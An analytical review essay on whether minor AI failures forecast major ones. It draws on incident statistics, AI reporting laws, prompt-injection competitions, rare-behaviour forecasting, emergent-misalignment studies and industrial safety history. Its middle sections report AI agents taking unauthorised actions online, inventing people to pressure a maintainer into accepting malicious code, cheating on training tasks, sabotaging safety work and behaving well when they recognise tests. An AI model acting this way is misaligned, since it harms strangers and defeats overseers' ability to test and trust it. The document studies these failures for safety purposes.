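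The monthly figures had a correlation of 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two series rise and fall in perfect step. A straight-line relationship with one series therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). News coverage lags behind events, so Abraham and colleagues also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a two-month shift, and no shift gave a statistically significant result. With so few months of data, a true correlation of around 0.3 would still be compatible with the results, so the study shows that the link is weak at best but doesn't rule one out.

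For the second comparison, Abraham and colleagues assigned each month to one of six phases borrowed from the study of epidemics, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once from the press record and once from the California reports. The two assignments matched in 15.3% of months. Given how often each phase appeared in each series, 9.7% would be expected to match by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it. Here it is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

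Part of this failure comes from the method. The press record placed 54% of months in the phase for no known incidents. California's reports never placed a month in that phase, so those months could not match. In the remaining 39 months, the two agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The series also covered somewhat different events, since the database included crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. A press record limited to the same cars in the same state might have matched California's reports more closely, but people who cite incident totals seldom make such adjustments.

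From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of press-reported incidents was roughly flat while the cars drove many more miles, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate were constant, random variation would produce a trend at least that strong about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues treat the result as a sign that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. The data are compatible with that explanation but do not establish it.

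They nevertheless argue that experts who know the industry can draw sound conclusions from press reports. To show this without using California's data, they set aside the Tesla crashes and read the remaining reports for signs of new deployments. They found Waymo's first known collision in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Two of these events matched important shifts in the mandatory data.

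The demonstration is useful evidence that incident reports can show who is deploying what and where, but not that they can measure risk. It assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that risk depends mainly on how far the cars drive. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning detects changes in deployment, not in how dangerous each car is. They also did the reasoning themselves instead of convening a panel that didn't know the answer.

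### More harm in total, less harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating harm and use separately, then comparing how fast each has grown. If use is growing and harm per use is falling, they call the trend "mitigating", even if total harm is still rising. If use and harm per use are both growing, they call it "escalating". When the direction of either is unclear from the evidence, they don't classify the trend. Two of their cases show that total harm and harm per use can move in opposite directions.

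| Case in the United States | Harm, 2024 to 2025 | Use, 2024 to 2025 | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm | Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response: 2.4 million to 4 million | Conversations: 4 million to 12 million | 60% to 33% |
| Self-driving cars | Reported crashes: 537 to 1,021 | Miles driven: 57 million to 187 million | 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles |

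The result for cars is the stronger of the two because crash numbers come from mandatory federal reports and only the mileage is an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's published figures. They used two estimates of Waymo's share of all self-driving miles, 49% and 68%, and averaged the results. Using either share alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, and the rate falls in both cases. They calculate a 91% chance that the trend is mitigating.

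For chatbots, that chance is only 59%. OpenAI published the share of ChatGPT users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning, and test results showing that its newer models respond better. Mengesha and colleagues applied both findings to every company's chatbots, so the fall from 60% to 33% depends on one company's measurements of its own products. The tests also used deliberately difficult conversations, so the share of bad responses is probably too high in both years.

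*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for advanced AI as a whole. It uses an incident index built from incident databases, lawsuits and company disclosures, and a usage index built from message volumes and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and usage about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the incident index mixes very different kinds of event.

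They also think that the worst losses from a single incident are growing. In 2022 the typical story was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If losses have a heavy tail, the expected loss can rise even as the incident rate falls. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has an interest in presenting the risk as both serious and manageable, but either of these two findings could be right without the other.

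### Why security failures are harder to count

The study of self-driving cars gives good reason to distrust press-based counts of security failures too. Those counts come from the same database, and the press again favours dramatic events with identifiable victims. The figure of 0.123 doesn't carry over, and the true link for security failures may well be weaker, because a collision leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, whereas a company whose assistant has leaked a file may never notice the leak. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. Few of those organisations are likely to have told a journalist.

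The experts' reasoning transfers even less well. It may be fair to assume that a self-driving company won't make its cars more dangerous from one year to the next. But a mail assistant can become more dangerous when attackers learn better tricks, even if its code doesn't change, or when its maker connects it to more of a customer's files.

Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. These attacks use AI rather than target AI products, but in both cases the adversary hides. From one year to the next, known breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, so the fall could easily be noise. To measure exposure, the researchers needed the number of attempted attacks, including failed ones,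 but no source reported it, and they left the case unclassified.

A substitute measure of exposure can be misleading. Abraham and colleagues estimated the use of deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) from the number of people who had bookmarked the main deepfake software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Bookmarks reflect interest in the tools, not how many fakes people make with them. The number of licences sold for office assistants would have a similar weakness, because an assistant that reads every incoming email is far more exposed to prompt injection than one that summarises only its owner's notes.

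### What the law makes visible

The study of self-driving cars got its reliable data from mandatory reports, but the new AI laws will probably not produce similar data on security failures. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an incident qualifies if it causes death or serious harm to health, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches laws protecting fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. Reports are due within two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. A separate article applies to the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

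California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if someone dies or is injured. Another trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). Only the clause on models that deceive their developers requires no actual harm, although the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk.

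New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition and takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have tied reports to critical harm, such as death or serious injury to 100 or more people. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents specifically.

These laws cover almost no near misses. EchoLeak had no known victims, so it would not have met any of the Californian triggers or, most likely, the European ones. Gomez and colleagues describe a breach that affects 10,000 people and causes distress but falls far below California's threshold for catastrophe. The case of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face is less clear. They evaded restrictions during a test of hacking, so the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception might not apply. Even then, it is arguable whether they deceived OpenAI in the sense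 the law requires.

Gomez and colleagues also point out that these laws assess each incident separately. Suppose one weakness causes a small leak at each of a hundred companies. Each leak may be too minor to report, although together they would be strong evidence of a common cause. The EU's rules for financial firms handle this better, because a firm must combine technology incidents with the same root cause before deciding whether they are serious.

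Incidents that companies report may still stay out of public view. California and New York do not require the reports to be published, and European reports go to different authorities that have no duty to combine or publish them. The public may therefore learn more about security failures through ordinary data-breach rules than through the AI laws. Meta's explanation of the Instagram takeovers, for example, came from its breach notice.

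### Voluntary reports and better data

For now, most of what outsiders know about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes comes from reports that companies chose to publish, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their test incidents. These reports can contain details no journalist could have found. But each company decides what to look for and how to describe it, which makes totals hard to compare. Gomez and colleagues give an example from mental health. OpenAI estimated how many users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measured how often conversations could leave people "disempowered". The two categories overlap, but nobody can add the figures together or use them to tell which company's product is safer.

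Voluntary reporting also makes a company that looks hard for failures and publishes them appear less safe than one that doesn't look. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting companies from some legal liability when they disclose near misses. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymous reporting system run by the US standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. They also want insurers to pool their records of AI losses. Insurers have been reluctant to do this in new markets because private data lets them price risks that their competitors can't.

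A rise in reports would not be enough to show whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous. Each report would need to include the dates of the event and its disclosure, and enough about the cause to link it with related cases. It is just as important to know how much the systems are used. For prompt injection, the most informative figures would be the number of sessions in which an assistant read outside material while it had access to private data, the number of attacks it resisted, and the number that succeeded. Vendors could log the sessions fairly easily, but they would still miss some attacks. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

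## Whether small failures in tests forecast larger ones

Tests are better than incident counts for finding out whether small failures forecast larger ones. Testers know how many trials ran without a failure, which people who count incidents seldom know, and they can change one detail and run the trial again. A failure too rare to appear in a test may become frequent once millions of people use the product, or a weakness may persist in later, more capable models. A narrow fault may also be a sign of a broader one that no one has observed yet.

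### From a thousand test queries to a hundred thousand

Companies test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to people who send it billions. A failure that happens once in a million queries will almost certainly not appear in the test but will happen many times a day after release. By the rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to learn more from the same number of queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

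A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 9,999 refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test samples one answer per query, so queries with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion will both nearly always pass. The first is far more worrying, and a tester can tell them apart by measuring the probability.

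Much of the danger comes from the few worst queries, so the method uses only those. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000) is then roughly what to expect from the worst of a thousand queries. Q(n) rises with n, because a larger sample is more likely to include a very bad query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the rise often follows a regular pattern:

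−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants. Taking logarithms again turns the pattern into a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten worst queries in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the share of queries becomes ten times smaller. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. An ordinary test of the same 1,000 queries would very probably have found no failures.

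Risk can also add up across many queries that are each very unlikely to cause harm. If 100,000 queries each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63% (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰).

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests, written by another model, for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because they could calculate that directly instead of sampling thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were.

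A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast anywhere from 0.1% to 10% counts as accurate if the worst query's true probability is 1%. The average error across all sizes was much larger, at a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that margin must have been far off. But a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the worst ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method, and an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

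Another experiment was more relevant to the fear that AI systems will pursue their own aims. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of standing instructions giving the same model different jobs and personalities. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being switched off, or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a forecast is most useful. The simpler method's error in those cases was 0.18, so the advantage was modest.

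All these results assume that queries after release resemble the queries in the test. That may be roughly true of ordinary users, whose requests next month will look much like this month's, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is not true of attackers, who change their wording when it fails. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much.

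Later work has done more to extend this approach than to test it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst of a set of unseen queries. But it treats 30% of its 7,725 queries as the test and the other 70% as the deployment, so it forecasts for a set little more than twice the size of the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method outside language models and trains agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates for individual rare events, which could be used as inputs to the forecasts. Simulating ordinary use cannot fully replace such methods, since OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses resolution when events are rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral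 Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). A more demanding test would forecast a real product's failures and compare the forecast with the failures observed in its first months of use.

The method forecasts how often a known behaviour will occur. A company that measures how likely its mail assistant is to forward files when an email contains an instruction to do so could estimate how often this will happen across many similar emails. It could not use the same measurement to predict how much damage a leak will do, which depends on a heavy tail of rare, very large losses, or whether the assistant will one day do something nobody thought to measure.

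### Whether newer models resist the same attacks

Public competitions that pay people to attack AI agents provide the best evidence on whether prompt injection is going away. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their own rules, for example by revealing a patient's records or making a forbidden purchase. Every model failed in all 44 scenarios. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

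The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up that tested only attacks planted in outside material. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried it out and gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

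| | 2025 competition | Successor reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attempts | Over 62,000 (about 3.4%) | 8,648 (about 3.2%) |
| What counted as success | Any of the targeted rule violations, by direct or planted attack | A harmful result from planted text, usually hidden from the user |
| Scenarios in which the most resistant model failed | All 44 | 13 of 37 |

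The second competition set a harder standard for success, so the nearly equal overall rates don't show that models failed to improve. It also had only about a quarter as many attempts per model, so the apparent progress in the last row may partly reflect that people had less opportunity to find a successful attack.

Comparisons within the second competition are fairer. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models in the contest and against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in it. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that drop is artificial, because the collection included attacks refined against the older model but none refined against the newer one. This is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop, though. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite also resisted attacks better than the earlier Nova 1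 Premier.

More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the attack success rate did fall as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Across all the models, however, the correlation between attack success rate and scores on a difficult science exam was only −0.31, and with so few models, chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The 2025 competition had also found little connection. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable future assistant will be safer.

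Even the lowest rate, 0.5%, matters when an agent reads a lot of hostile material, because a thousand malicious inputs would produce about five successful attacks. Real attackers would usually do worse than the contestants, who could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they needed to trigger. But the number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which suggests that the contestants were not close to running out of working attacks.

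In the replays, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, never worked on Opus. A public failure in a well-defended assistant is therefore strong evidence that its rivals are vulnerable, while a failure in a poorly defended one may be weak evidence about the best products. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which is hard to explain unless those models share a weakness. This result is better evidence of a common cause than a list of breached products, because the testers tried the same attacks on every model.

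The models in both contests are now well behind the best available. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have repeated the later competition several times, most recently in August 2026. They planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, which stops developers from preparing for old scenarios. However, attacks could then succeed less often because the scenarios are harder or because the models are better. Replaying a fixed set of attacks avoids that problem, but developers can train their models against attacks they have already seen.

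### When a narrow fault comes with a broader one

Prompt injection is one weakness that appears in many products. A more alarming possibility is that one fault in a model is a sign of quite different faults in the same model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

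In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples to use in a computer security class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly malicious. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the wider change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether something similar could happen in a developer's normal training. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to do worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour. When asked to work on a piece of AI safety software, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard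 safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Two models can therefore cheat equally often on the same task but behave very differently elsewhere, so someone who sees only the cheating can't tell how a model will behave in other settings.

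More recent work suggests that training a model on a narrow fault makes it misaligned broadly but unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions drew out much more misalignment than others. They could predict how badly a model would answer a question after the narrow training from its internal activity on that question beforehand, so the training seems to act partly on tendencies the model already had. The researchers also tried different training schedules but did not find a good way to teach the narrow task equally well with less of the broad effect.

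These experiments give little reason to see a hijacked mail assistant as generally malicious, since its fault was being too obedient. The findings are more relevant to models that learn to cheat during training, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done before the July 2026 intrusion. Even for those models, an incident is harder to interpret than an experiment, because investigators have to infer the cause from its effects, whereas the experimenters knew the cause from the start. Cheating makes a broader fault more likely, but nobody knows by how much.

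### Unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026 that its own tests had caused an incident. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In ten runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

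The 8% average covers models with very different rates. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs (21%), and one came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs, though by the rule of three that excludes only a combined rate above about 7%. The ten runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used.

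The test conditions made such behaviour more likely than in a commercial product. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The 8% is a poor estimate of how often agents behave this way in offices, but it is good evidence that capable models will sometimes deceive strangers, without being asked to, in order to finish a task.

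Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the company's own test incidents partly to two problems in its models, biased reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both problems in the documents it publishes with new models. A small failure in testing did come before a larger one outside it, but this is less impressive as a prediction because those documents list many kinds of odd behaviour, and it is easy in hindsight to pick out the two that mattered.

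### Asking a model and watching it

UK AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a point shortly before it had submitted the malicious code, this time in a simulation where it could harm no one. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it whether the attack would hurt anyone.

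After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. This result depends somewhat on the question's wording, because only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

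This matters for any test that asks a model questions, including the multiple-choice questions that Jones and colleagues used to forecast power-seeking. They warned that a model's answers might not match its behaviour on more open-ended tasks. For Mythos 5 at least, the mismatch was severe, so even an accurate forecast of its answers would have predicted its actions badly. Tests need to include long, difficult tasks with tools, although these are slower and more expensive to run thousands of times.

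### What tests miss when models recognise them

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in that comparison that didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation so often that they couldn't trust the results. It is therefore hard to tell whether a drop in bad behaviour from one generation to the next means that the developer fixed the problem or that the model became better at spotting tests.

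Passing safety tests is much weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognise most of the tests and behave well in them. Suppose an unsafe model attacks in 30% of the situations it takes to be real. If it never recognises a test, its chance of passing twenty independent tests is less than 1 in 1,000 (0.7²⁰), so twenty passes would be strong evidence that it is safe. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, it fails only 3% of tests, and its chance of passing all twenty is about 54% (0.97²⁰). Twenty passes would then barely distinguish it from a safe model. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, and testers seldom know what share of their tests a model has recognised.

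Forecasts from small tests to large deployments assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source. If a model can tell them apart and acts differently, the assumption fails and the forecast is less reliable, even when the wording is nearly identical.

Models that suspect a test of their alignment tend to hold back from bad behaviour, but Mythos 5 repeatedly gave the false claim that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it thinks the situation is artificial. That seems right, particularly since some models also describe real situations as simulations. One failure that a developer could have dismissed on those grounds led to a real incident.

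Good behaviour in tests deserves more suspicion than failures do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes as a limitation of its assessment.

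### Reassurance that rests on limited ability

In that report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low". Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but this outside check was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing.

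Risk that is low because of good training might stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models have limited ability, the reassurance lasts only until they become more able.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's findings suggest that a developer relying on its models' lack of an ability may not know when they gain it.

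The size of a present failure is a poor guide to what the same fault could do later, unless one also knows what kept the damage small. In UK AISI's incident, a volunteer was suspicious enough to reject the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases and dependent on human vigilance. A model that wrote more convincing messages might have got the code accepted. Being more persuasive would have helped less against a technical barrier, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face got past technical barriers too.

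## What other industries learned from small failures

Companies have used AI agents for only a few years, which is too short a time to see how often minor failures come before disasters. Mines, refineries, airlines and nuclear plants have decades of records. In some of these industries small failures have been early signs of large ones, but at least one company was reassured by a fall in small failures before it had an explosion.

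### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published an estimate that still influences workplace safety. Out of every 330 accidents, he wrote, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich also believed that accidents without injuries mostly have the same causes as major injuries. If he was right, a company can prevent its worst accidents by studying the far more common ones that injure nobody.

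Manuele (2011) argues in *Reviewing Heinrich* that the ratios have no known basis, and he doubts that the data behind them ever existed. Nobody has found Heinrich's records, and his description of them changed between editions of his book. In the first edition, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, mentioned a study of more than 5,000 cases. At Heinrich's ratios, over 4,500 of those would have been accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents.

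The top category of Heinrich's triangle also includes less severe injuries than many people assume. Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer as major, which in practice meant almost anything that needed more than first aid. Manuele describes a safety director who thought one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year confirmed the ratios, but all 31 were major injuries by Heinrich's definition.

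Manuele's evidence comes from American insurance claims for workplace injuries, which became less frequent from the 1990s onwards. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell by only about a third as much as the number worth less than $2,000, and the number worth over $50,000 fell by about a fifth as much. This is good evidence against the belief that cutting small accidents cuts serious ones in proportion, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated, since serious claims fell too. Manuele allows an exception for frequent accidents that involve a source of high energy, such as a moving vehicle or a live electrical contact, because these could easily have been much worse.

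### A test on 27,446 mines

American mines must report accidents to the government, including certain dangerous events that injure nobody. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, used these reports to follow 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They counted each mine's accidents by severity each year, then checked whether anyone died there the following year.

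The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means that each additional accident of that kind was associated with 10% higher odds of a death the next year.

| One more of these in a year | Odds ratio, considered alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
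| Lesser injury that needed more than first aid | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the link between small accidents and deaths in the middle column comes from the size of the mine. Large mines have more accidents of every kind, including fatal ones. In the full model, doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death by about 70%. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for mine size, ordinary injuries were almost useless for predicting deaths.

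Surprisingly, events with no injury predicted deaths even though ordinary injuries did not. Each additional event in a year went with about 2% higher odds of a death, so ten more would go with about 22% higher odds (1.02¹⁰). Yorio and Moore offer a plausible explanation. About three quarters of these events were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or working face of the mine, and a rock fall that hits nobody differs from a fatal one mainly in where the miners were standing. A strained back can keep a miner off work for weeks without being any sign of a weak roof. However, Yorio and Moore did not compare the causes of the different accidents, so this explanation remains a guess.

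When Yorio and Moore measured severity by days lost instead, the results looked more like Heinrich's triangle. Mines that had lost more than 100 working days to injuries had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that had lost none, after allowing for hours worked. Mines that had lost 16 days or fewer were no different from those that had lost none. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they tried several ways of grouping the days and chose boundaries where the effect changed.

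A study of government data on mines found that lesser accidents can predict deaths. It concludes that mines can reduce the risk of deaths by reducing lesser accidents, although by an unknown amount. The data support the prediction better than the remedy. If weak roofs cause both rock falls and deaths, strengthening roofs will reduce both, but a campaign against strained backs might lower the accident count without saving anyone. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found, with significant caveats, that lesser accidents in mines can predict deaths a year later, but it used the same government databases, so it adds little independent support.

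### The refinery with a record-low injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while the valve that should have drained it was closed. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack, evaporated and exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180.

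The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) found that a very low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about the danger before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive. Six days before the explosion, the site's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might also be the best ever.

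But the number of times that material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP recorded this figure but did not use it to manage the plant. In the years before the disaster, the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most restarts. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events. Consultants who surveyed employees a few months before the disaster found an exceptional fear of catastrophe, and workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts".

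At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed alarms, which can kill many people at once. BP had become good at personal safety and had mistaken its low injury rates for evidence that its process safety was also good. The panel noted that other companies used injury rates in the same way.

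The earlier releases from the stack were much better evidence about the tower's safety than the injury rate was. They involved the same equipment and the same kind of release as the disaster, and differed mainly in how much liquid came out and whether it ignited. A better injury rate could not have shown that the tower was safe, because the measures that prevent falls don't fix a broken gauge.

Neither inquiry set out to collect data on refineries where leaks rose but nothing exploded, so their findings can't show how strongly a rise in leaks predicts a disaster. The case against using injury rates to judge explosion risk doesn't depend on such data. BP was confident because it assumed that a good injury record meant a low risk of explosion, and one refinery was enough to show that this assumption could be badly wrong.

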